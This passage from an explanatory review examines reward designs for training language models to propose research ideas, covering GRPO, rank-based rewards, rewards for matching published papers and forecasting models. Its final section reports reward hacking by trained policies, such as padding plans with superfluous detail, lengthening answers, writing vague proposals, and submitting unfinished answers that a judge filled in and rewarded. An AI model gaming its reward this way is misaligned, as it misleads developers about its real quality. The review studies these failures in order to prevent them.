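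The scale of the reward can't be the only cause. In mathematics, the gap between the starting program (0.48) and the best idea from search (0.694) is much wider, yet the best result didn't improve there either. GRPO raises the average reward, while a scientist who can tolerate some failures cares more about the best idea. One breakthrough and ten failures may be worth more than eleven small improvements, but the small improvements can easily have the higher average reward. Evolutionary search avoids this problem because it keeps the best idea however many others fail.

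Si, Yang and colleagues tried showing the policy its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalizing ideas that resembled each other. None clearly helped in the first few rounds, and the researchers stopped the trials early.

### RiVER: learning from scores when nobody knows the optimum

A different way of turning results into rewards might help. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one called RiVER, developed for programming contest problems whose best possible answer nobody knows. One such problem is to write a program that plans a short route through many cities. A computer can check that a route visits every city and measure its length, but it usually can't find the shortest route in a reasonable time.

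The policy writes 16 programs for a problem, and each runs on the same ten hidden test cases. Averaging the raw scores would give too much weight to cases with large numbers. Suppose program A finds routes of 10,000 km on a large map and 60 km on a small one, while program B finds routes of 10,100 km and 40 km. A has the lower average, even though its route is only 1% shorter on the large map and B's is a third shorter on the small one.

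RiVER therefore ranks the programs separately on each test case. If G is the number of programs and r is a program's rank, its score is:

score = 1, for the best program

score = (G − 1 − r) ÷ (G − 3) − 0.5, for any other valid program

score = −1, for a program that fails

The fraction in the second line ranges from 0 to 1. With 16 programs, second place earns 0.5 and last place earns −0.5. If two programs tie for first place, they share a rank of 1.5 and each earns 0.5, so the policy gains less from writing the same good program twice. A program's advantage is its average score over the ten test cases, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

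A policy may write ten versions of a familiar method and only one of a better method. If the ten have advantages of 0.2 each and the better one has an advantage of 1, training reinforces the familiar method twice as strongly overall. The large reward for first place also makes this less likely, by raising the winner's score further above the rest.

Lin and colleagues used RiVER to train two models on 12 contest problems. One was a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, whose contest rating rose from 845 to 987. That moved it from ahead of about 14% of human contestants to about 22%. It also gained an average of 2.4 percentage points on ordinary programming tests, where answers are right or wrong. Training on the raw scores instead raised its contest rating to 903 but had little effect on the ordinary tests. For the other model, raw scores also improved results on the ordinary tests, but less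 than RiVER did.

RiVER would score the four pre-training ideas above −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. An ambitious idea that wins half the time and fails half the time would average 0 instead of −0.55, so training would no longer discourage it. But Lin and colleagues tested contest programs rather than research ideas, and their scoring programs are deterministic. The result of a short training run depends partly on chance, so ranking could turn a lucky run into a clear winner.

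### A measured result is also a proxy

Even a perfectly measured result may not be the one researchers care about. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied research loops in which a language model repeatedly edits a training program, runs it and keeps the edits that improve a chosen metric. The loops never train the model that proposes the edits.

Its proposals still narrowed, so avoiding reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a wide search. Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%, although the edited code looked as varied as before. On one task, the variety fell from the equivalent of about six equally common kinds to about three.

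He and colleagues also checked the improved programs on separate tests of related abilities. For comparison, they ran a loop that picked edits at random from a list the model had written in the first round. The table shows the gains after 300 rounds. Gains on the separate tests are approximate, calculated from the published gains and the share that carried over.

| Task | Ordinary loop, chosen metric | Ordinary loop, separate tests | Random edits, separate tests |
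|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (reduction in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Prompt writing (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The ordinary loop's gains on its chosen metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times its gains elsewhere. It improved that metric about twice as much as random editing did, but most of this advantage disappeared on the separate tests.

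Some shortfall is natural, because a model that improves at school mathematics won't necessarily improve as much at the science questions in the separate tests, but much of the ordinary loop's shortfall was avoidable. He and colleagues also built a modified loop that favours neglected kinds of change and rejects near-repeats. Every ten rounds, it checks a second metric and undoes recent edits if the two metrics diverge too far. This loop improved the chosen metric almost as much as the ordinary one, and on average 74% of its gain carried over to tests that no part of the loop had used, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop.

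The same doubt applies to the ideas that evolutionary search found. Si, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether those ideas work on larger models or other datasets, and most of the ideas would be useful only if they did. They also rewarded only effectiveness, so training did not favor new ideas over well-known ones.

### Predicting the result instead

If a model could predict results accurately, developers would not have to run an experiment for every idea. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained models to do this with 11,488 pairs of published methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. Given the test's goal and descriptions of two methods, the model predicts which scored higher. Kale and colleagues' reward model had no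 examples like these, in which two ideas for the same goal had different outcomes.

As in Tong and colleagues' tests, the model has to answer correctly with the two methods shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. On language-processing tasks, a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. When the two methods had performed similarly, the trained model scored 70.9%.

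The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs were probably harder, since they included near-ties and GPT-5 also did worse on them. But the loss of its lead suggests that the trained model had learned a good deal about particular leaderboards. The methods in the main test came from the same leaderboards and years as the training data. A version trained to reason before answering did slightly better in the other fields, at 49.1%, and scored 67.5% on a separate collection of pairs built by other researchers.

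Published methods are also an easier test than a policy's ideas would be, because nearly all of them worked well enough for someone to report. Their leaderboard scores can also reflect a larger model or a later date as well as a better idea. Mule and colleagues suggest using their models to supply rewards but have not yet shown how well these work in a system that generates ideas.

In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) predict only whether an automated research agent can carry out a proposal. They had an agent called CodeScientist attempt 1,222 proposals, five times each. About 29% succeeded, 52% failed and the rest were unclear. Success meant that the agent ran the experiment as described, whether or not the result supported the hypothesis. A small model trained on these outcomes picked the successful proposal in 81% of 186 pairs, up from 52% before training.

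Feasibility may be easier to judge in advance than effectiveness. Experts rated HARPA's proposals as more feasible than a rival system's, by 0.78 points out of 10, and CodeScientist later completed 20 of HARPA's 40 proposals and 11 of the rival's 40. A model that predicts feasibility could avoid many wasted experiments. As the only reward, though, predicted feasibility would favour proposals that are easy to run, which Si, Yang and colleagues' policy had already learned to produce.

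### Research that cannot run in a sandbox

The strongest results for execution rewards come from software, where experiments can run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which a failed experiment harms nobody. Even there, experiments need a lot of computing power. At 25 minutes and eight GPUs per idea, the 68 rounds of pre-training, which aimed to improve one small program, could have used about 29,000 GPU-hours.

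Most sciences have no such sandbox. An ecologist may have to wait years to see how a forest responds to a change, and a chemist has to buy materials and make the compound. A medical trial needs volunteers, ethical approval and often years of follow-up. Training with GRPO would require results from a group of treatments before a single update.

GRPO also requires bad ideas to compare with the good ones. A bad idea in Si, Yang and colleagues' experiments received a reward of 0, but testing a bad medical treatment would mean giving it to patients. No ethics committee could approve a trial merely to provide a poor result for comparison.

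Simulations and forecasts might replace some of these trials, but they are least reliable where they would be most useful. A simulation contains only the mechanisms its developers know about, and a forecaster trained on past trials may do badly on a new kind of treatment, much as Mule and colleagues' model lost its lead outside language processing. Real trials often rely on proxies too. A trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure because counting deaths would take too long, but a drug can lower blood pressure without reducing deaths.

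Rewarding only experimental results would also influence which research questions a policy learns to propose. Vasu and colleagues give their scorer a description of what CodeScientist can do, so it ranks proposals lower if they need human participants or private data. That is sensible for choosing what CodeScientist should run next, but as a training reward it would teach the policy to avoid much of medicine and social science. Goel and colleagues could train a policy on medical papers because a rubric can score a plan for a clinical trial without any patients being enrolled, though the score doesn't show whether the treatment works.

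## Does resemblance to one published idea measure quality?

Researchers usually spend months on an idea before they publish it, and reviewers have often examined it. An idea that resembles a published one is therefore more likely to be good than an idea picked at random. But a policy trained on resemblance also learns from the low rewards it receives for ideas that don't match, so those rewards must be accurate too.

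### Four possible cases

An idea can be good or bad, and it can match the reference idea or not. A yes-or-no reward like the one Salimi and colleagues use treats the four combinations as follows.

| | Matches the reference idea | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Good idea | Reward of 1, correctly | Reward of 0, so training discourages a good idea |
| Bad idea | Reward of 1, so training encourages a bad idea | Reward of 0, correctly |

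If the paper took the causal approach to reliable reasoning, a sound plan based on sampling scores 0. A causal plan can score 1 even if it needs data that nobody can collect, because the judge ignores datasets.

The harm depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose that 200 of a policy's 1,000 ideas are good, and that 10% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones match the reference. That gives 20 good matches and 16 bad ones, so a match raises the chance that an idea is good from 20% to 56%, which makes it useful evidence of quality in this example. Of the 964 ideas that don't match, 180 are good, or 19%, so a failure to match is almost no evidence that an idea is bad.

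GRPO trains the model on both the ideas that match the published one and those that don't. In a group of eight with one match, three good ideas that don't match and four bad ones, the match gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages the three good ideas as strongly as the four bad ones. The graded scores in DeepInnovator and MoRI give partial credit for partial closeness, but they still favour the published paper's approach.

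### What a comparison can detect

An idea can match a paper only if it addresses the paper's problem and describes a particular mechanism, so irrelevant or vague proposals don't match. Many papers present what specialists would see as the natural continuation of earlier work, so a policy that matches many of them has learned what the usual next step in a field looks like.

A reward that compares a proposal with a published method trains the model on the mechanism, which is the part language models seem to do worst. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature published up to the end of 2025, then compared them with 11,566 papers that researchers in the same four areas of computer science published between January and August 2026. The proposals agreed with the human papers much more often on problems and motivations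 than on concrete approaches and research plans.

But an idea that is better than the published one can't score higher than the published idea itself. The comparison also misses good ideas that reviewers rejected or that nobody wrote up. Any flaw in the paper becomes part of the standard. Salimi and colleagues' analysts list a paper's assumptions among its core elements, so a proposal that corrected a false assumption would count as contradicting the paper on that point.

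Good ideas that match no particular paper appear to be common. Zhong and colleagues also compared the human papers with one another. A language model summarized each paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a judge checked which of these features also appeared in any of the five most similar papers. Features that papers seldom share counted for more. By this measure, human papers shared only 10.5 to 13.9% of their content with their nearest neighbours. Many of those neighbours addressed different questions, so the figure would be higher for papers on the same question. Still, a policy could write ideas as good as the published ones and rarely match any given paper.

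The same study has some of the best evidence for using resemblance as a measure of quality. Experts who rated proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

This supports comparing an idea with a whole field more than comparing it with one paper. If a tenth of papers take a certain approach, an idea that uses it has a 90% chance of not matching one randomly chosen paper, but only about a 0.5% chance of matching none of 50. The experts were also rating untested proposals and may have favoured what they knew, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study did.

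### Averaging over thousands of papers

Defenders of match rewards can reply that individual comparisons don't have to be fair, an argument also made for next idea prediction. If each published idea is a sample from the good ideas for its problem, the errors should cancel out over thousands of papers.

Suppose that many papers address questions like the one about reliable reasoning, and that the policy can't tell from a question which approach its paper took. Suppose also that four approaches are equally good, but researchers publish them with different probabilities: 0.4 for sampling, 0.3 for extra training on worked solutions, 0.2 for a symbolic reasoning module and 0.1 for the causal approach. The references are then a fair sample of what researchers do.

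A policy that copies these frequencies proposes sampling 40% of the time, and 40% of those proposals match. Adding up the four approaches gives its overall rate:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.30

A policy that always proposes sampling matches the published idea 40% of the time. It earns a third more reward than it would if it also proposed the three other approaches, which are just as good.

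Training would move the first policy towards the second. The first policy's average reward is 0.30 and sampling earns 0.40, so GRPO makes sampling more likely and the symbolic and causal approaches less likely. Extra training on worked solutions earns the average reward at first, but less than the average as soon as sampling becomes more common. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives rare matches more weight, which weakens the shift towards sampling in this example but does not reverse it. Using more papers doesn't help, because it only makes the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 easier to learn.

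A KL penalty limits the effect. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under a match reward gives each approach a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(match probability ÷ β)

If the policy starts from the true frequencies and β is 0.1, the share of proposals that use sampling rises from 40% to about 74%, and the share that use the causal approach falls from 10% to about 1%. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) would leave even less variety.

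The reply is therefore right that random errors cancel, but a preference for the most common approach remains. This preference is weaker where the policy can distinguish between questions, because it can then learn that some need sampling and others need causal methods. The preference may do little harm to one researcher who wants one reasonable idea, but it matters more when thousands of researchers ask the same policy and all receive the same suggestion.

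### Rewarding probability instead of a match

The preference for the commonest approach comes from rewarding a match, and a different score avoids it. Suppose the policy states a probability for each approach and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one in the paper. If p is an approach's true frequency and q is the policy's probability for it, the expected reward is:

expected reward = Σ p × ln q, summed over the four approaches

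| Probabilities for sampling, extra training, symbolic and causal | Expected match | Expected log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (true frequencies) | 0.30 | −1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.39 | −2.78 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | Minus infinity |

The true frequencies p earn the highest expected reward. Subtracting that reward from the expected reward of any other probabilities q leaves Σ p × ln(q ÷ p). The logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus one, so this sum is at most Σ p × (q ÷ p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the difference can't be above zero, and it reaches zero only when q equals p everywhere. Intuitively, the logarithm heavily penalizes a policy for treating a real possibility as nearly impossible.

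The result applies directly to ordinary imitation, in which a model learns to give high probability to the words of the reference. It applies less well to the likelihood-based part of MoRI's reward, which depends on the probability of the published method given the policy's reasoning. If the reasoning commits to one approach, the model will give that approach a high probability, perhaps 0.97, and each of the others 0.01. A policy that commits to the four approaches at their true frequencies then has an expected log probability of about −3.23. A policy that always commits to sampling, the most common approach, has one of about −2.78, so it again earns the higher reward.

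Reasoning that keeps all four approaches open could still score −1.28. The logarithm therefore rewards accurately forecasting what researchers will publish, which differs from proposing varied ideas. Gu and colleagues also convert the gain into levels and give more weight to overall similarity, so the guarantee does not apply to their full reward.

Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns how often researchers publish an approach, not how good the approach is. If researchers rarely publish an excellent approach, a perfect forecaster will rarely propose it.

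### The reference as a target and as an aid

Goel and colleagues used Llama-4-Maverick's reference solutions in two ways while training their 4B policy. Claude-4-Sonnet scored all the results below against the rubrics.

| What Claude-4-Sonnet scored | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 24.1% |
| Policy before training | 12.0% |
| Policy after imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
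| Policy trained with a 4B grader that saw only the rubric and guidelines | 20.0% |
| Policy trained with a 4B grader that also saw the reference solution | 21.7% |
| Best policy, trained with a 30B grader that also saw it | 29.7% |

The reference solutions scored twice as high as the untrained policy, so they could have been a useful target at first. But the best policy later outscored them, and rewarding closeness to them would have penalized it for improving on them.

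The policy's plans were not necessarily better than the published research, because Llama-4-Maverick's summaries of that research left out important details and reasons, even though it was given both the paper and the rubric. Gu and colleagues had three PhD researchers rate methods without knowing their source. 15 methods from real papers averaged 3.29 out of 5, and 15 from MoRI averaged 2.76. Fuller versions of published ideas can evidently still be better than what a trained policy writes. A developer who rewards closeness to a poor summary loses much of that advantage.

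Goel and colleagues trained the policy to reproduce the reference solutions and kept the version that best predicted unseen ones. Its average loss per token on the unseen solutions fell from 1.984 to 1.127. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability it gave to each correct token rose from about 0.14 to 0.32. Over the same training, the share of rubric items its plans satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The policy had learned the style of the reference solutions, down to the same first word, but its plans failed to meet requirements stated in the goal. When language models compared plans without a rubric, they also preferred the best policy's plans to this policy's 97.7% of the time.

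The results of imitation training depend on the quality of the text the model copies. Salimi and colleagues trained a model to imitate 80 pairs of questions and abstracts. Experts rated its ideas higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.11 against 2.83 out of 5) but lower for feasibility (2.82 against 3.29). In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write examples using notes on how a published paper built on earlier work. A policy trained to imitate these examples improved, though reinforcement learning produced larger gains in finding gaps and new directions.

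Showing the reference solution to the grader had a small positive effect, 21.7% against 20.0%, with a margin of error of 0.8 points on each. The grader scores each requirement and treats the reference as only one example of how to meet them, so resembling the reference does not in itself raise the reward. When the reference is the target, every difference from it lowers the reward, even a change in wording or an improvement.

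The comparison is suggestive but confounded, because the imitating policy and the graded policies differ in training method as well as in how they used the reference. Goel and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would have been to train a policy by reinforcement learning to match the reference solutions.

*Re-Search* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use published ideas as aids. In the study, models saw only the research problem from each of 200 machine-learning papers and searched for the paper's core idea by asking yes-or-no questions. They could recognize a good idea or question when offered one, but often couldn't produce one. Gao and colleagues suggest supplying outside ideas during the search.

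Criteria taken from a paper can still require the paper's own method, as three items in Goel and colleagues' printed rubric did. Chen and colleagues also reward a policy for satisfying criteria from one paper, and their printed example has the same problem. The example is about training a model across many computers, some of which send false data. One criterion requires "adaptive clipping", a limit on each computer's influence that changes with the share of computers that are faulty. This is the paper's solution, so a policy that proposed a different one would fail that criterion.

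### Which ideas become references

Authors and reviewers select which work gets published, so published papers are not a fair sample of good ideas, although the calculations above assumed they were. Suppose researchers try two equally good approaches equally often, and reviewers accept 30% of papers on the familiar one but only 15% of papers on the unfamiliar one. Two thirds of the accepted papers will then use the familiar approach. A match reward pushes the policy to propose that approach every time, and a log-probability reward teaches the policy to propose it two thirds of the time instead of half. Salimi and colleagues use only papers with high review scores, which could add to the imbalance if reviewers also score unfamiliar work lower.

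Dropping the selection has drawbacks too. Goel and colleagues found that a policy trained on medical papers outscored one trained on arXiv preprints in six of eight arXiv subjects. They suggest that the preprints were lower quality because many had not been peer reviewed. This explanation is uncertain because the differences were mostly small and the medical policy trained for 140 steps instead of 100. If it is right, developers have to choose between references with more mistakes and references that more strongly reflect reviewers' preferences.

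Reference ideas that pass review aren't necessarily exceptional either. The PhD researchers who rated Gu and colleagues' samples gave the real papers' methods an average novelty score of 3.33. On the scale Gu and colleagues wrote for their automated judge, 3 is a meaningful but expected improvement and 4 is a strong advance.

### Hints in the question and answers in memory

A language model writes each training question after reading the paper, so the question can favour the paper's answer without naming it. In Salimi and colleagues' example about drug molecules, the phrase "without hand-engineered features" excludes a family of older methods and points towards methods that learn their own features, such as graph neural networks. A researcher facing the open problem would have to decide whether hand-engineered features were the obstacle.

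Their rules against revealing the solution can also cause the opposite problem by making the question too broad. For one paper, the resulting question was how to automate and accelerate the generation of new research ideas. Every method in this field is an answer to that question, so a proposal's failure to match the paper's method is almost no evidence of its quality.

Reading lists give stronger hints. Chen and colleagues give their policy the five to seven earlier works that most influenced the target paper. To check the lists for 20 papers, they asked each paper's authors which works had shaped their ideas. The lists included 93.7% of the works the authors credited, and the authors called only 3 of the 134 listed works unimportant. The lists are therefore accurate, but they were made with hindsight, and no researcher starts a project with nearly everything irrelevant already removed from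 the reading list. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues' models had to search between 30,000 and 95,000 papers in each area.

A policy may also have memorized the published method, so developers filter papers by date. This works only if they use the date the text became public. Salimi and colleagues used the archiving date, but ICLR posts submissions online months before the conference, so a paper could appear there before its authors archived it elsewhere.

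A model trained on a paper will not necessarily reproduce its ideas. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, models trained before 2026 covered more of the 2026 papers' ideas than newer models that might have been trained on them. In the area of machine learning systems, for example, Llama 4 Scout covered 4.3% of the human papers' ideas and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite covered 1.4%, when each was given only the definition of the area. But Gemini's proposals were much more alike, and a repetitive set of proposals covers fewer papers whether or not the model has memorized any of them. A better test would give one model matched questions from before and after its training cutoff.

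### Several references for one question

With several references, a developer could reward an idea for matching any of them. If each question in the earlier example came with five papers drawn at random, the chance that at least one used a given approach would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

| Approach | Chance of a match with one reference | Chance of a match with any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.40 | 0.92 |
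| Extra training | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Symbolic module | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Causal | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Sampling now earns a little over twice as much as the causal approach, down from four times. The most common approach still earns the highest reward, so adding references reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

To remove it, the reward has to depend on the whole set of proposals. Zhong and colleagues do this when they measure which literature the models cite. They calculate how closely each proposal resembles its nearest human paper, and how closely each human paper resembles its nearest proposal, then combine the two averages:

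combined score = 2 × first × second ÷ (first + second)

In the example with four approaches, a thousand sampling proposals would score 1 on the first average, because each has a counterpart, but only 0.4 on the second. Their combined score would be 0.57, while a set that included all four approaches would score 1. Zhong and colleagues use the measure to evaluate models, not to train them. To serve as a reward, it would also need a rule for dividing credit among the proposals in a set.

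*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) makes a coarser comparison, between the overall spread of human and model ideas rather than between individual ideas. Models receive the titles and abstracts of four to eight studies behind each published paper and write an idea. Each human and model idea is then labeled by why it is needed and how it fills the gap. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison from shared prior work in which models mostly bridged existing lines of research and combined methods, while human papers were far more diverse. Rewarding models for matching a published idea could narrow their range further.

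Finding several references is harder than using them, because few papers answer exactly the same question. Developers could look in the public leaderboards from which Mule and colleagues took their pairs of methods. They could also pay several experts to answer each question independently. This would cost more, but the answers would include ideas that nobody had published.

### An experiment that could settle it

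Researchers could test the measure by collecting a policy's ideas for about a hundred questions and choosing, for each question, one idea that matches the published paper and one that does not. Other researchers would carry out both ideas without knowing which was the match. If the matching ideas gave clearly better results, resemblance would be a good measure of quality. If the two groups did about equally well, a match reward would be discarding good ideas. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed 103 hours per idea, so testing 200 ideas would take about 20,600 hours at that rate. A first version might therefore use software questions that an automated executor can handle.

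A second experiment could show why match rewards help, where they do. Developers would train three copies of one policy on the same questions. They would reward the first for matching the published idea, the second for matching a different workable idea from the same leaderboard, and the third for satisfying a rubric that accepts either idea. Held-out graders would compare the copies' ideas, and the executor would test a sample and count the distinct approaches that worked. If the second copy improved as much as the first, the benefit would come from practice at writing relevant, specific proposals, and the particular paper would hardly matter.

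## Does the reward model itself become the target, and can that be prevented?

Training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its reward. If the reward model overrates long ideas, the policy learns to write longer ones, and its score rises even if the ideas don't improve. Exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking. The risk exists whether the reward uses reference ideas, rubrics or learned preferences, because in most of these designs a language model scores the policy's text.

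### Goodhart's law in numbers

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen even when the judge has no particular bias. Suppose an idea's score is its true quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best-scoring of 100 ideas scores about 3.5 on average.

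Its quality is only about 1.8. An idea comes top partly because it is good and partly because the error favoured it, and when the two vary equally, half of the winning score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of 0 is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

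Choosing by score still helps here. An idea picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and the idea with the highest true quality among the 100 would have about 2.5. Choosing from more ideas helps further because, under this rule, a higher score means higher expected quality.

Quality can fall only if some of the judge's errors are of a different kind. Suppose one idea in 1,000 contains something that makes the judge give it a 10, and these ideas have an average quality of 0.

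| Ideas to choose from | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's quality, random errors only | Winner's quality, with rare exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

An exploit is usually absent from a set of 100 ideas, but one is almost certain to appear among 10,000 and score highest. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because a policy that finds an exploit by chance can learn to produce it every time. A full run of Salimi and colleagues' training involves about 297,000 judged proposals, which gives the policy many chances to find one.

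### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in general-purpose language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large model. They then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

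They did this either by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The formulas for the gold score use d, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting policy would write. It is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so choosing from 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model.

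| Method | Gold score | Highest at | Back to its starting value at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | d × (a − b × d) | d = a ÷ 2b | d = a ÷ b |
| Reinforcement learning | d × (a − b × ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | d = e^(a/b) |

The last two columns come from setting the slope, and then the score, to zero. By these formulas, a developer loses the whole gain by going twice as far as the best point with best-of-n, or about 2.7 times as far with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000.

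Reward models that were larger or had more training data allowed higher gold scores. Larger policies started out better and gained less, but they did not exploit the reward model more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too.

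Research ideas have no gold score, so developers can't see where quality peaks. They need a substitute that was not used in the reward.

### Where two graders of research plans diverged

Goel and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet as such a substitute. It graded with the same rubrics as their training grader, which was a frozen copy of the starting policy. The frozen copy's score rose throughout training, but Claude's score began to diverge from it at about step 120.

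Vagueness was the most common guideline violation that the graders listed at the start, and plans did become more specific. After about step 140, however, only the frozen copy's grades for specificity kept improving. Goel and colleagues read some of the later plans and found more superfluous detail, which they suspect was inflating those grades. For example, a rule for when an automated process should stop and the name of the file that records its progress both make a plan look specific, but only the rule makes it more useful.

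The graders disagreed in a different way about cost and effort. The frozen copy rated plans as increasingly efficient during training, while Claude rated them as decreasingly efficient. The training reward favored worse plans on this guideline, so stopping early could limit the damage but not undo it.

Goel and colleagues chose the policy from step 100 for their main results because it came before the divergence. Human experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's on feasibility only 36.4% of the time, which suggests that Claude was right about cost and that the fault was already present at step 100.

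Claude is a useful check but not an independent one, because it helped select the rubrics and the researchers consulted its scores throughout development. If a rubric item wrongly required one paper's method, both graders would reward the policy for meeting it, and their scores would agree. The divergence between their scores therefore shows when the policy began to exploit the weaker grader's judgement, but not when it began to exploit the rubrics.

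Testing on new prompts is a weaker safeguard. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the reward rose on prompts not used in training, but the responses were scored by the same judge as in training. This is evidence against memorization of the training prompts but not against reward hacking, since padding that fools a judge on one research goal will probably fool it on the next.

### What removing the KL penalty did

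Goel and colleagues got better plans from their smaller 4B policy when they removed the KL penalty, even though the penalty is the standard defence against over-optimization. After 200 steps with the 30B grader, Claude judged that the policy's plans satisfied 29.7% of rubric items without the penalty and 23.3% with it.

The earlier example with equal variances helps to explain this. Suppose that a policy's ideas vary in that way and that training reaches the best policy for a KL penalty of strength β. Then:

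average score = 2 ÷ β

average quality = 1 ÷ β

With a penalty coefficient β of 2, the score is 1 and the quality is 0.5. Halving β doubles both. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves but does not change the direction, and half of the gain in score is error at both settings. If the penalty holds the policy back before quality peaks, it also prevents real improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found much the same. In their experiments, a policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point got about the same gold score with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

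On this account, the 4B policy was still improving when the penalty restrained it. Goel and colleagues checked the plans for reward hacking and saw none. Without the penalty, the plans had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. But the 30B policy, also trained without a penalty, later included too much specific detail. The result supports dropping the penalty if the developer monitors training with a held-out grader and is ready to stop. It doesn't show that a policy can safely train with neither the penalty nor these safeguards.

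Salimi and colleagues also set the penalty to zero, so their defence depends almost entirely on the judge.

### Length, padding and unfinished answers

Length is the easiest exploit to understand. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer. They attribute this to longer plans being more likely to touch on each rubric item, and to language model judges tending to rate longer texts higher. They responded with the 750-word cap on the final plan, but did not limit the reasoning before it. Fan and colleagues penalize ideas outside the range of 3,000 to 5,000 characters. These defences are robust because a simple program measures the length, so persuasive wording has no effect on the count.

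But a length cap doesn't change the judge's preference, so the policy can still learn to produce whatever resembles thoroughness within the limit. Goel and colleagues' later plans contained superfluous details even though they were limited to 750 words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* similarly found that a correction for length did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

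Salimi and colleagues address length in the training update instead, using their version of Dr. GRPO. They multiply the advantage of every token in an answer by:

weight = (1 ÷ answer's length) ÷ (group average of 1 ÷ length)

If one answer has 300 tokens and another has 900, their tokens get weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so each answer has a total weight of 450. But if both answers fail, training discourages each token of the longer one only a third as strongly, so failed answers can get longer with little penalty. The weighting also doesn't change the reward, so if the judge accepts padded answers more often, padding still earns more reward on average.

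Vague proposals can also score well, because they contradict nothing in the reference paper and a generous reader can find the paper's method in them. Salimi and colleagues observed such proposals during training, along with ideas full of specific but irrelevant detail. Their analysts' element-by-element comparison is meant to catch both. Fan and colleagues require their scorer to give reasons before a score, which they say makes it more rigorous. *TIGER* has another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring.

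In one exploit that Salimi and colleagues report, the policy submitted unfinished answers that left out the idea itself. The judge, which had the question and the published abstract, supplied the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract well, and rewarded the policy. A grader that is given the answer is especially prone to this error, so including the abstract made comparison easier but also created the flaw.

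Salimi and colleagues responded by instructing the analysts to end the discussion when they found an idea missing, and not to supply it themselves. This relies on the same kind of judge to notice the problem. *Rubric-Grounded RL* is stricter with invalid outputs, giving them zero reward without trying to repair them. A separate completeness check, made before the judge sees the reference, would follow the same principle.

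Each remedy here addresses an exploit that researchers had already noticed. Long answers and answers with no idea in them are easy to notice. An experiment that looks convincing but wouldn't test the hypothesis is much harder to spot.

### Separating the reward from the comments

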